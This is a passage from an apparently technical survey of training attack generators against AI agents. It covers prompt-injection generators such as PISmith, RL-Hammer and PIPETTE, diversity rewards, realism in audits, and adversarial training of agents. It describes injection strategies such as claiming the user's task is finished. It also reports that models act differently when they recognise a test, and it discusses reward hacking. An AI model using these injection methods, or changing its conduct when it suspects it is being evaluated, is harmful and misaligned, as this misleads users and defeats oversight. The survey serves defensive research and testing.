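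He and colleagues also chose cases in which simple fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore come from a stress test on known weak points and are a poor guide to how often the agents would fail on an ordinary task. Their preferred explanation for the gap is that PISmith applied the same few strategies to more cases, which left other strategies available to the searches, but they do not claim that this is the only cause.

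### Rewards for varied text

The simplest remedies measure how much the generator's words vary. PISmith uses an entropy bonus, as the repaired version of PAIRED did. A constant bonus would push a language model towards random text, so PISmith's applies only when the entropy drops below a threshold, such as 0.5. Its strength also depends on the average reward r̄:

β = β_base + (β_max − β_base) × (τ − r̄) / τ, for r̄ below a threshold τ

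β is close to its maximum when almost every attempt fails, and it falls to its base value as r̄ rises to τ. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of successful texts by up to five when successes are rare.

The larger advantages and the entropy bonus both help when successes are scarce. *PISmith* tested them against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 sets of question-answering and document tasks. Ordinary GRPO succeeded in 5% of single attempts on average. This rose to 9% with only the larger advantages, 57% with only the entropy bonus, and 87% with both. However, the bonus weakens as successes become common, which is when the generator starts to rely on one trick that works. Entropy is also a weak measure of strategic variety. An average entropy of 0.5 per token (in natural-logarithm units) over a 50-token text corresponds to about e^25, or 70 billion, equally likely texts, and all of them could be rewordings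 of the same trick.

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained their generator, RL-Hammer, without a penalty for drifting from the original model. Perez and colleagues had used this kind of penalty to prevent collapse, but Wen and colleagues found that even a small one limited the attack success rate. RL-Hammer reached a success rate of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5 on a benchmark of simulated tool use, but it tended to converge on one pattern per run. In one run, it put the same polite sentences before and after every injected request, so an attacker could have reused them as a template without the generator.

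To encourage variety, Wen and colleagues added a second reward for texts that differed from one another. They tried several measures of similarity. Word overlap (BLEU) counts shared word sequences. Embedding similarity compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. They also asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge how alike the texts were. In the table, lower similarity means more variety.

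| Extra reward during training | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity by language-model judge | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Low embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Low similarity by judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Low overlap and low embedding similarity | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

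The diversity scores improved a lot, and the success rate barely fell. But when Wen and colleagues read the texts, they found that the generators were still using the same strategy. The generator trained to reduce word overlap had changed capital letters and swapped words. The one trained on embeddings had put an irrelevant trivia question in front of the usual injection, which changed the embedding of the whole text.

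The judge column shows that this collapse is hard to detect automatically. The judge's similarity score fell from 0.96 to 0.01 for the generator trained on embeddings, even though that generator received no reward from the judge. A judge that reads the complete text can evidently mistake the filler for variety. In the second row, word overlap fell while embedding similarity rose.

Wen and colleagues found that generators trained from different random seeds settled on different strategies, including a deferential one and a commanding one. Training several generators and pooling their attacks is therefore a simple partial remedy for collapse, though each run takes as much compute as the last, and two runs can still find the same exploit.

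### Changing how the generator explores

If a reward compares texts only within a group, the generator can write eight different texts for one case and then repeat the same eight for the next. Curiosity rewards address this with a memory of past inputs. According to *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026), *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives higher rewards to inputs that the generator has not produced before. This makes repetition less rewarding throughout training. Whether it produces new strategies depends on how novelty is measured, because the generator can use the same filler to raise a score based on wording or embeddings.

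Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of looking for the output with the highest reward. Given three strategies with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a generator that sampled this way would use them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time, and would have no incentive to drop the weakest.

GFlowNets sample individual texts, not strategies, in proportion to their reward. If one trick has 1,000 wordings and another has ten, all equally effective, the first will make up about 99% of the samples. This removes the incentive to produce only the single best text, but a strategy that is easy to reword can still make up most of the samples.

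Ozcam and colleagues tested the method on a small scale, using a 1.7-billion-parameter generator to attack a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. After supervised training alone, 8% of the generator's inputs succeeded and their average embedding similarity was 0.62. After GFlowNet training and a final stage of training on its own best attacks, 79% succeeded and the similarity was 0.54. The generator became much more successful without becoming more repetitive by this measure, though Ozcam and colleagues still list the high similarity of the attacks as a weakness. They did not compare it with a generator trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the variety came from the GFlowNet.

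*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates choosing attack goals from training the generator. A language model first writes a varied list of goals, and reinforcement learning then trains the generator to write an attack for each one, so the variety of goals doesn't depend on the generator's reward. The generator writes several attacks in a row (ten in the reported tests) and gets a higher reward for a successful attack that differs from its earlier ones. On prompt injection, the attacks became more varied over the steps, until they were nearly as varied as those from simple prompting without this training.

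The researchers also had trouble measuring variety. One version of the generator earned its variety reward only for differences in style, not in goal. This version looked most varied when they measured style, but the ordinary multi-step version looked more varied when they compared whole attacks. They printed examples alongside the scores because they did not think the scores could establish which version was more varied.

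Training on varied goals does not guarantee varied strategies, because a single trick, such as claiming that the user's task is finished, can introduce almost any request. In the experiment by He and colleagues, RL-Hammer and PISmith trained on hundreds of AgentDyn cases and still seem to have reused their tricks. A wider range of training tasks does make the generator more reliable. *PISmith* reports that going from 100 training examples of one kind to 300 of three kinds raised the success rate per attempt against Meta-SecAlign-8B from 87% to 99%. This is probably because a trick must work in more settings to be rewarded, so the success rate can rise even if the generator learns no additional tricks.

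Archives prevent one successful exploit from taking over by storing each kind of scenario separately. Samvelyan's thesis does this for video-game football with a method called MADRID, which divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball. MADRID repeatedly picks a stored situation, changes it a little, and estimates the target agent's regret. The new version replaces the situation already in its cell if its regret is higher, so a situation that defeats the agent near one goal can't displace one from midfield.

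Rainbow Teaming applies the same idea to prompts. Each cell corresponds to a combination of prompt features, such as the kind of harm and the style of attack. A language model rewrites a stored prompt, and a preference model determines whether the new version replaces the one in its cell. Meta has used the method to test and improve its Llama 3 models, according to Samvelyan. The archive guarantees variety only in the features that the developer listed. If the features describe topics, a single trick can fill every cell, and a strategy that nobody thought to list has no cell. Rainbow Teaming searches for attacks without training a generator, although a developer could store a trained generator's attacks in the same kind of grid.

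### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE tries to reward new strategies directly, without a predefined list of them. It builds, in four steps, a dictionary of the strategies that have already worked.

1. A small language model reads each successful attack and writes a record for every strategy in it. The record has a name, the relevant passage, and an explanation that leaves out details of the task, such as email addresses and amounts of money.
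2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector.
3. An algorithm finds 32 vectors, the entries of the dictionary, so that a combination of a few entries comes close to each explanation.
4. A language model writes a name, a description and an example for each entry, based on the records that best match it, and the program merges near-duplicates.

Step 3 is known as sparse dictionary learning. If the columns of X are the explanations, the columns of D are the dictionary entries, and Γ gives the amount of each entry in each explanation, the algorithm minimises

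½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁

The first term measures how far the combinations are from the real explanations. The second penalizes the total amounts in Γ, which forces most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few entries. Using a few entries suits attacks because one text often combines several strategies. One entry that PIPETTE learned covers attacks that pretend the current task is complete, and another covers attacks that disguise the request as part of the agent's own workflow.

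When a new attack succeeds, the program picks the five entries that match it best. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully those entries account for the way the attack misleads the agent. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and averaged over the attack's records, this rating is the explained share. The extra reward is

success × (1 − explained share)

A successful attack that uses a known trick and has an explained share of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.1, while one that works in a new way and has an explained share of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns 0 however original it is, so the generator cannot earn this reward by writing nonsense. Changing the capitalization of a known attack or adding filler should leave its explained share high, because the records in the dictionary describe what an attack does.

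He and colleagues calculate separate advantages for this extra reward and the ordinary reward for success, then add them with weights of 0.5 and 1. Suppose all six attacks in a group succeed, five through the known trick and one in a new way. The ordinary reward gives every attack an advantage of zero. The extra rewards are 0.1 for each of the five and 0.8 for the new attack, with a mean of 0.217 and a standard deviation of 0.261. The new attack therefore gets an advantage of 2.24 and the others −0.45, or 1.12 and −0.22 after weighting. This moves the generator towards the new strategy when ordinary training would have stopped.

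This calculation also shows two weaknesses. Because the program divides by the standard deviation, the size of the difference cancels out. If five attacks earned 0.10 and one earned 0.12, the last would still get an advantage of 2.24, so small errors by the rating model could steer the training. The reward also doesn't help an experiment that fails. One failure among five familiar successes gets a weighted total of about −3.35, which is worse than the −2.24 from the ordinary reward alone. PIPETTE therefore still needs the entropy bonus it retains from PISmith to keep the generator experimenting.

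The rating scale is also coarse. The rating model is instructed to give 2 out of 5 to an attack when known entries cover between 30% and 75% of its weighted components. If the rescaling is linear, an attack that is 70% familiar has an explained share of only 0.25 and earns 0.75. A generator might learn to reuse an old trick with one small new component each time.

The dictionary has to change during training, or the generator could find one strategy missing from it and repeat it indefinitely. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps. It keeps the old records so that the generator cannot earn reward by returning to an earlier strategy, and it adds only new attacks with an explained share below 0.5 so that thousands of repeats do not dominate the entries. The generator makes 1,800 attempts between rebuilds, so it still has plenty of time to exploit a new strategy before the reward for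 it disappears.

He and colleagues also used the dictionary to measure collapse. For each generator, they built a dictionary from the successful attacks found up to each point in training and measured what share of the unseen ChatInject attacks it explained. For RL-Hammer, the explained share levelled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. For PISmith, it stagnated or drifted downward. For PIPETTE, it kept rising, to about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models.

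PISmith's downward drift must come partly from the measurement, because a collection that only grows cannot lose a strategy, so its true coverage cannot fall. According to He and colleagues, repeated strategies may crowd out rarer ones when the algorithm fits the entries. The score therefore reflects how often a strategy appears as well as whether it appears at all. The researchers acknowledge that they have not checked the rating model against human judgement, and ChatInject is only one family of attacks.

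PIPETTE broke more cases than either of the other methods, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-3.1-8B, so it did not sacrifice success for variety. It collected 8,299 successful attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama. Part of its advantage may come from a different sampling schedule. PIPETTE worked on 12 cases per step and the other two methods on four, so over 250 steps each case came up about five times instead of about twice. A cleaner test would run PIPETTE with and without the dictionary reward and keep everything else the same.

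### Signs that a generator has collapsed

Some signs of collapse appear in the training records. If nearly every group contains only successes, the updates have stopped, and the generator will not find anything new however long training continues. The developer can then add a reward for new strategies or block the trick that the generator has learned. If nearly every group contains only failures and the entropy is falling, the generator has collapsed before learning to attack. In that case, the developer can add an entropy bonus or start with an easier target.

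A developer can also test for a template by taking the words that the generator's successful attacks share, wrapping them around injected requests the generator has not seen, and running the results against the agent. If this fixed template succeeds about as often as the generator, the generator has learned one trick. Counting the most frequent words and phrases is quicker and would have caught the "invisible" questions, but it would miss a generator that keeps its strategy and changes its vocabulary.

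Someone has to read a sample of the successful attacks and sort them by how they mislead the agent. This is how Wen and colleagues found what their automatic scores had missed. In a random sample of 50 attacks, a reader has about a 92% chance of seeing an example of a strategy that makes up 5% of all the attacks, but only about a 39% chance if it makes up 1%. The developer can repeat this at several points in training. If the number of successful attacks keeps growing but the list of strategies doesn't, the new attacks mostly repeat strategies already on the list.

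Automatic variety scores are useful if the generator has not trained on them. Even then they can mislead, as GPT-4o-mini's did when the generator added trivia questions. Removing task details and filler before scoring helps, because names and account numbers can make two copies of the same trick look different.

A second generator trained from another random seed gives an idea of how much the first one missed. Suppose someone reads the attacks and finds 12 strategies from one generator and 10 from the other, with 4 in common. The formula ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two samples would give 12 × 10 / 4 = 30 strategies in total, of which the two runs have found 18. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that all strategies are equally easy to find. Both generators probably find the easy ones first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too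 low.

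## Keeping generated scenarios possible and realistic

A generator can reach a high attack success rate with scenarios that could never occur or that no agent could handle safely. Generated scenarios therefore need to meet three requirements. Each scenario must have a safe way through, so that a better agent could have avoided the failure. The generator must change only what a real user, attacker or accident could change. The scenario must also be likely enough to matter.

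A scenario can meet any two of these criteria and still fail the third. For example, an office assistant might read its user's email and pay suppliers' invoices. The user asks it to pay everything due today, and the generator tries to get it to pay the wrong account.

In one scenario, a fraudster has broken into a supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice with a new account number. Real fraudsters do this, and the generator writes only what a fraudster could write. But the test also counts a late payment as a failure, and the assistant can't ask the user or contact the supplier. Since the assistant can't tell the invoice from a genuine one, it risks failing whether or not it pays, and the failure reveals nothing about the assistant.

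Suppose instead that the generator adds a sentence to the user's request confirming that the new account is correct. Users often write such sentences, and the assistant could safely ask for a second confirmation. But an outsider who can only send email cannot edit the user's request, and an assistant that then pays that account is following its user's instructions.

A generator might produce a scenario in which three honest suppliers with nearly identical names all change banks on the same morning, and the assistant mixes up their accounts. The scenario is possible, because suppliers control their own invoices, and a careful assistant could avoid the mistake by comparing the account numbers. But the coincidence is so unlikely that it may never happen.

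A developer can check that each task can still be completed safely by writing a safe solution and rerunning it after the generator's changes. Regret and learnability also help, because both are zero when no policy can succeed. A program can limit what the generator controls by accepting only the body of an email from it and inserting that text into an otherwise fixed inbox. OpenAI also used validity checks when it trained GPT-Red. Likelihood is harder to check because it requires a model of how often things happen, which aviation researchers had.

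### Searching for the most likely failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for near collisions between simulated aircraft. They were testing prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing collision-avoidance system, TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues looked for the most likely route to a failure because some route almost always exists. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into another driver's lane at the last moment.

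At each step, their generator chooses a disturbance x, which here means the pilots' speed, climb and turn commands when they are not following the system's advice. A statistical model built from radar records of US airspace supplies p(x | s), the probability density of those commands in situation s. The reward is

- log p(x | s) at each step before the end
- R_E if the episode ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one

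*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) says researchers generally set the constant R_E to 0. The miss distance d is how close the aircraft came to each other, so the generator gets credit for a near miss. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the generator maximises the probability of the whole path by maximising the sum of its rewards.

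For example, suppose two three-step paths each end in a near collision. The first contains two ordinary manoeuvres, each with probability 0.5, and a violent turn with probability 0.0001, so its reward is −0.69 − 0.69 − 9.21 = −10.6. The second contains three slightly unusual manoeuvres, each with probability 0.1, so its reward is 3 × (−2.30) = −6.9. The generator chooses the second path, which is 40 times as likely.

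The penalty for a safe ending must be large compared with the differences in log-probability, so the scale of d matters. A flight with three ordinary manoeuvres that misses by 500 feet receives a reward of −2.1 − 500, which is less than the reward for either near collision. If the program measured the same miss as 0.1 miles, the safe flight would receive −2.2, more than either near collision.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions that were realistic but likely to lead to trouble. In 18 of them, the search found a near collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, it found near collisions in 25. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. These figures describe how often the search worked and are not failure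 rates for the system. When a search found nothing, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed a near collision.

The three-aircraft search exposed a rare coordination problem. The aircraft exchanged messages in pairs, and sometimes all three received conflicting messages. The system then instructed every pilot to fly at the same climb rate, so the aircraft got no further apart in height. The developers already knew and were working on it.

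Other failures the search found were less useful. In some, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another as they passed, leaving the pilots too little time to respond to any advice. One encounter began in a position that the aircraft might never have reached. In others, pilots first manoeuvred against the system's instruction. Lee and colleagues point out that their simulator left out the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive, so real pilots would make sudden blunders less often than the model predicted. A reward for likely scenarios therefore depends on how accurately the model estimates their likelihood. A system that intervened early enough to prevent these improbable blunders would also raise more unnecessary alarms.

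A second version of the method runs ACAS X and TCAS in parallel from the same random seeds and rewards the generator when one has a near collision and the other does not. Across 2,700 starting positions, it found 10 where only ACAS X had a near collision and 22 where only TCAS did. If one system avoids the collision, a safe way through probably existed. PAIRED's reference agent is meant to provide the same kind of evidence. The comparison of ACAS X and TCAS is not conclusive, because once the two systems give different advice, the pilots' later manoeuvres can differ as well.

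These searches grew a tree of possible paths without training a network. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning reached more probable failures than tree search, and more efficiently.

### Natural prompts for language models

There is no equivalent of radar records for the messages an assistant will receive. The usual substitute is a language model, which assigns a probability to any text. A fluency penalty adds this to the generator's reward:

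R = success + β × (1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the division by n, the generator could raise its reward just by writing less. But an average can hide a few nonsensical tokens. If 95 tokens have a log-probability of −2 and five have −12, the average is −2.5, the same as for a text that is slightly unusual throughout.

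A penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Perez and colleagues used against collapse, also favours fluent text. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, use one too. If p₀ is the starting model, the divergence is

average of −log p₀(x) over the generator's texts − entropy of the generator

The first term penalises texts the starting model would rarely write, and the second rewards variety. If a generator always wrote the same question, and the starting model would write that question once in a million attempts, the divergence would be 13.8. If the generator divided its attempts evenly among 1,000 equally rare questions, the divergence would be 6.9.

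Neither penalty measures whether the situation described in the text would arise. A well-written email can score well while describing a coincidence that never happens, and a real user's message can score badly because it contains typing errors, pasted logs and two languages. Calling a scenario likely also requires a stated distribution of prompts, which *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* makes explicit. The researchers found that its probability estimates agreed with direct random sampling where they could run both, but they did not validate the estimates for much rarer behaviour.

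Some generators look for ordinary prompts that cause rare behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn a description of a behaviour into varied prompts that elicit it. They liken this to Bayesian inference, which would weight each prompt by how common it is, multiplied by how likely it is to produce the behaviour.

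Transluce, a non-profit research lab, extended this work in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). According to a profile of the lab in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, its generators learned to write realistic prompts for Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The prompts elicited previously unknown behaviour, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages.

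The difficulty is again the lack of early successes. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann says the lab addresses this by sampling from a separate proposal model that shows the behaviour more readily, then correcting for the difference. This gives a lower bound on how strongly the target tends towards the behaviour, which Transluce calls the propensity bound.

A bound of this kind follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the target gives reply y to prompt x, let q(y | x) be the same for the proposal model, and let s(x, y) be the judge's score, between 0 and 1. Then

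log(average of s over the target's replies) ≥ average over the proposal's replies of [log s + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

Suppose only two replies show the behaviour, and the target gives them with probabilities 0.0008 and 0.0002, so its true rate is 0.001. If the proposal model gives each reply half the time, the bound is 0.0008. If it gives them 80% and 20% of the time, matching the target's proportions, the bound is exactly 0.001. The bound also distinguishes prompts that almost never elicit the behaviour from slightly better ones. If a new wording makes both replies ten times as likely, the reward rises by log 10 ≈ 2.3, although a handful of direct samples would probably show no change.

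Computing the bound requires the probability that the target gives a particular reply, which is easy to get for the target's developer or for anyone testing a model with public weights. The bound has had mixed results as a training signal. Burzyński and colleagues used it to train jailbreak generators on eight behaviours at once. On behaviours not used in training, these generators succeeded in 60.0% of attempts against one model, compared with 7.0% for generators trained directly on the target. When they trained a separate generator for each behaviour, the bound produced successes in only one of 12 settings.

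The bound measures how often a prompt causes a behaviour, not how often people write that prompt. The same caution applies to *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later Transluce catalogue of more than 1,300 behaviour patterns in six open-weight models. Each pattern is a response to a single user message. One model encouraged self-harm when a user asked for a ritual to mark a friendship, and another replied in Russian to an English question about an ethical dilemma. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of the target's replies and others consistently, but a rare behaviour can matter more than a consistent one if many more people write the prompt that causes it.

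Chowdhury and colleagues found that automated searches often exploited gaps in the judge's rubric. An early version of their self-harm judge, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They had people review the results over several rounds and revised each rubric until the judge's decisions matched the reviewers'.

### Chance events the agent cannot see

Even when each scenario is realistic, the agent can learn the wrong behavior if the generator changes how often scenarios occur. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2022) calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift. Its main example is a self-driving car that cannot see ice in advance, on roads that are rarely icy. A generator that selects icy roads because they are difficult may teach the car to drive slowly in all weather.

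In one game used to demonstrate the problem, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent cannot see which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. The apple is correct 70% of the time, so always choosing the apple earns 2.1 on average and always choosing the banana earns 3.0. If a generator made the apple correct in 90% of training games, the apple would average 2.7 and the banana 1.0, and the agent would learn to choose the apple, which is the worse choice in the real game.

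In the experiment, a regret-based generator kept switching the correct fruit, because making the agent's less preferred fruit correct always produced more regret. Agents trained this way did worst. Agents trained on random games also did badly because they struggled to learn to cross the rooms. Agents did best when the generator chose the number of rooms but the apple's chance of being correct stayed at 70%.

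The same distortion could affect the office assistant. Suppose 1% of notices of a new bank account in real use are fraudulent, and 80% of fraudulent notices and 20% of genuine ones lack a phone number. A notice without a phone number is fraudulent about 4% of the time. If paying a fraudster costs 10 and delaying a genuine payment costs 1, the assistant should pay. If half of the training notices are fraudulent, the chance that a notice without a phone number is fraudulent rises to 80%, and the assistant learns to hold the payment. Jiang and colleagues show that, if every situation found in real use can also occur in training, the distortion matters only when the agent cannot work out the hidden fact from what it has observed. If the assistant could verify each account number, the share of fraudulent notices in training would not change the best policy.

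The simplest correction, called naive grounding, draws the hidden facts at their natural rates and lets the generator choose everything else, but then the car rarely practises on ice. The full method, SAMPLR, adds a correction to robust level replay.

1. The program selects a difficult track, which may have a lot of ice, and the agent drives on it.
2. At each step, the program calculates how likely different ice conditions are, given the natural rate of ice and what the agent has experienced so far.
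3. It draws one set of conditions from that calculation and applies the agent's action to them in a second copy of the simulator, set to the same physical state.
4. The agent learns from the reward and next state in the second copy.

The agent therefore practises the skids and recoveries that ice causes, but learns the value of each action as if ice were as rare as it really is. Jiang and colleagues prove that if training reaches the best policy for this objective, that policy is also the best under the natural rates in every situation that came up in training.

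They tested this in the car-racing game by adding invisible patches of ice on which the car could neither accelerate nor brake. In training, the natural rate of ice averaged about 6% of the track. The table gives average returns over ten training runs on the Formula One tracks.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random tracks | Robust replay | Replay with natural ice rates | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
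| Natural rate | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR kept its performance at the natural rate and coped much better with heavy ice. Uncorrected replay selected less ice than random sampling did, probably because ice-free tracks offer higher returns and therefore more regret. It did worst at every rate, but not because it made the car too cautious. A generator can therefore understate a danger as well as exaggerate it.

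SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to any state. It also needs a known natural rate for each hidden fact. A simulated inbox could meet the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, because nobody knows exactly what share of account-change notices are fraudulent, and fraudsters can change that share.

### Scenarios that look like tests

A language model may also recognise that a scenario is artificial and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Most of the evidence comes from auditing tools such as Petri, in which one language model, the auditor, acts as the user and invents the tool results while a judge model scores the target's behaviour. Anthropic first applied Petri to 14 models using 111 written instructions. The auditor follows those instructions instead of learning from rewards, but the target may still recognise its scenarios as artificial,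 as it may with a trained generator that writes whole scenarios.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, a language model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target receives it and requests a rewrite if something looks implausible. It also revised the written instructions, for example by adding specific names and places and putting opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation. Across the Claude models, the classifier alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the revised instructions by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so a 47.3% reduction would take a model that mentioned being tested in 40% of conversations down to about 21%. The figures count only suspicion the model stated. Anthropic expects unstated suspicion to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

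The classifier cannot remove every sign of a test. Some signs, such as the target's unusual authority or access to secrets, are needed to elicit the behaviour the auditor wants to study. Several models also took fewer unprompted actions in more realistic scenarios, apparently because some of them missed the subtler opportunities. A developer who looked only at the scores could mistake this for better behaviour.

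Another approach is to give the auditor material from real deployments, as Anthropic did in a later Anthropic Fellows project. It supplied system prompts, tool definitions and codebases for audits of reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a test without doing the task. The realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model mistakes the audit for the real conversation, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Petri 3.0 can use a target's actual system prompt and surrounding software, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*.

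Better prompts alone are not enough to make an audit realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator that wrote more realistic single messages for audits of flattery towards users. The full conversations remained just as easy to tell from real ones, because the scenarios were harmful and the conversations had an unnatural structure. Win rates in pairwise comparisons are also an unstable measure of realism. *Measuring eval awareness* found that the same transcript could win or lose depending on whether the judge saw it first or second, though the experiment used only two judge models, both from Anthropic.

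It is also unclear whether models misbehave more or less when they recognise that they are being tested. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that Claude models misbehave more when they are less aware of being tested, while researchers studying other models have linked lower awareness to less concerning behaviour.

What a trained generator learns depends on how the target behaves when it suspects a test. If the target becomes more careful, realistic scenarios succeed more often and the generator learns to write them. If the target treats an obvious test as a game and misbehaves, the generator learns to make its scenarios look fake. In that case, the developer needs a realism filter, and the generator should get no reward for scenarios the filter rejects. The filter is itself a judge, so the generator will also learn to exploit its errors.

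### Deliberate attackers and unlikely inputs

The case for limiting a generator to likely scenarios is weaker when someone is trying to cause the failure. A strange string of characters may have almost no chance of appearing in an honest email, but an attacker who knows it works can send it to every user. The question is then whether an attacker could find the string. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* points out that a jailbreak that looks useless after thousands of attempts may still work after a million.

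A fluency penalty can hide real vulnerabilities, because the generator stops exploring unnatural text that an attacker could use. The penalty is more justified when the attacker also has to get past a person or a filter that would notice gibberish. Developers can also train one generator with the penalty and another without it.

When Anthropic tests whether models would take harmful actions on their own initiative, it looks for the most concerning actions a model might take if given the opportunity. It does not estimate how often that opportunity would arise.

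The other two requirements still apply when there is an attacker. The attacker can write a bizarre email but cannot edit the user's request, and a test in which every action counts as a failure is still uninformative. Likelihood also matters for the parts of the scenario that the attacker does not control, such as the user's task and the other messages in the inbox. For example, three honest suppliers with nearly identical names are unlikely to change banks on the same morning, but a fraudster can arrange this by registering three companies with those names.

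## Training the agent on the failures found

Each realistic failure gives the developer an example to train on. For a prompt injection, the example has three parts: the user's task, the injected task, and the text that made the agent switch to the injected task. The developer then trains the agent to ignore that text and still finish the user's task.

### Collecting attacks once or continually

The simplest plan is a single pass in which the developer freezes the agent, trains a generator against it, saves the successful attacks, and then trains the agent on them. PIPETTE works this way, and He and colleagues save successes from every stage of the generator's training. If the generator had collapsed onto one kind of attack, sampling only from the finished version would miss the kinds it used earlier.

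Training removes some weaknesses but may create others, and attacks collected from the old agent cannot reveal the new ones, so earlier projects alternated between finding failures and training on them. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) trained a classifier to block story passages in which someone is injured. People searched for passages it missed, the researchers added these to the training data, and the search began again. Afterwards, people needed about twice as long to find a new failure (26 minutes instead of 13 when they had a tool to help them). *MART* (Ge and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human searchers with a language model and trained it and the target model in alternation. After four rounds, the rate of unsafe replies had fallen by up to 84.7%.

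The second round can be harder to start than the first. After PIPETTE's training, searches allowed about 250 attacks per case broke at most 10% of the 40 test cases. A generator that restarted from the original agent's weights might therefore find too few successes to learn from. He et al. give this as one reason for stopping after one round and leave further rounds to future work. Instead of restarting, a developer could continue training the generator that broke the old agent.

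### Copying, preferring or rewarding good behaviour

Supervised training teaches the agent to copy a good example. The developer first runs the agent on the user's task with nothing adversarial present and records a successful run. The developer then inserts the attack and trains the agent to take the same actions anyway, by minimising

loss = −Σ_t log π(a_t | H′_t)

Here a_t is the recorded action at step t, and H′_t is everything the agent has read by that step, including the attack. If the user asked the agent to pay the rent, the recorded actions might be opening the landlord's email and sending the payment. After training, the agent should take those same actions when the email also contains a stranger's instruction to forward the tenancy documents.

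The recording is useful only while the agent follows it. If the trained agent first searches its contacts instead of opening the email, the recording has no example of what to do next, and small departures can add up over a long task.

Preference training takes two responses to the same attacked input, one that continues the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and makes the first more probable relative to the second. Meta-SecAlign, one of the targets in earlier experiments, was trained this way. A newer method, SecOPD, has the agent write its own response, then moves its probabilities towards those of a teacher model that reads the same material without the injection. Both methods reduced performance on clean tasks in tests by He and colleagues. Meta-SecAlign completed 29.90% of the clean AgentDojo tasks, compared with 40.21% for the Llama model it started from. SecOPD reduced the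 rate for a much stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 93.81% to 84.54%.

Reinforcement learning can train the agent without a reference answer. The agent attempts each attacked task several times, and a judge scores the attempts. Training then makes the better attempts more likely, using the same group comparison that trains the generators. Because the agent learns from its own actions, it gets feedback even when it takes an unusual route. The result depends heavily on the reward.

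### Why the reward must include the user's task

In a jailbreak, the user's request is itself harmful, so a refusal is an acceptable answer. In a prompt injection the user has asked for something legitimate, and an agent that stops working has failed the user even if it has avoided the attack. PIPETTE therefore uses this defence reward:

reward = T × (1 − A)

T is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if it carries out the injected task and 0 otherwise. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if T is 1 and A is 0. On a task with no attack, the reward is T.

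*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with T − A instead. The table compares both rewards with one based only on whether the agent avoided the injected task.

| What the agent did | Avoidance only | Defence reward | T − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
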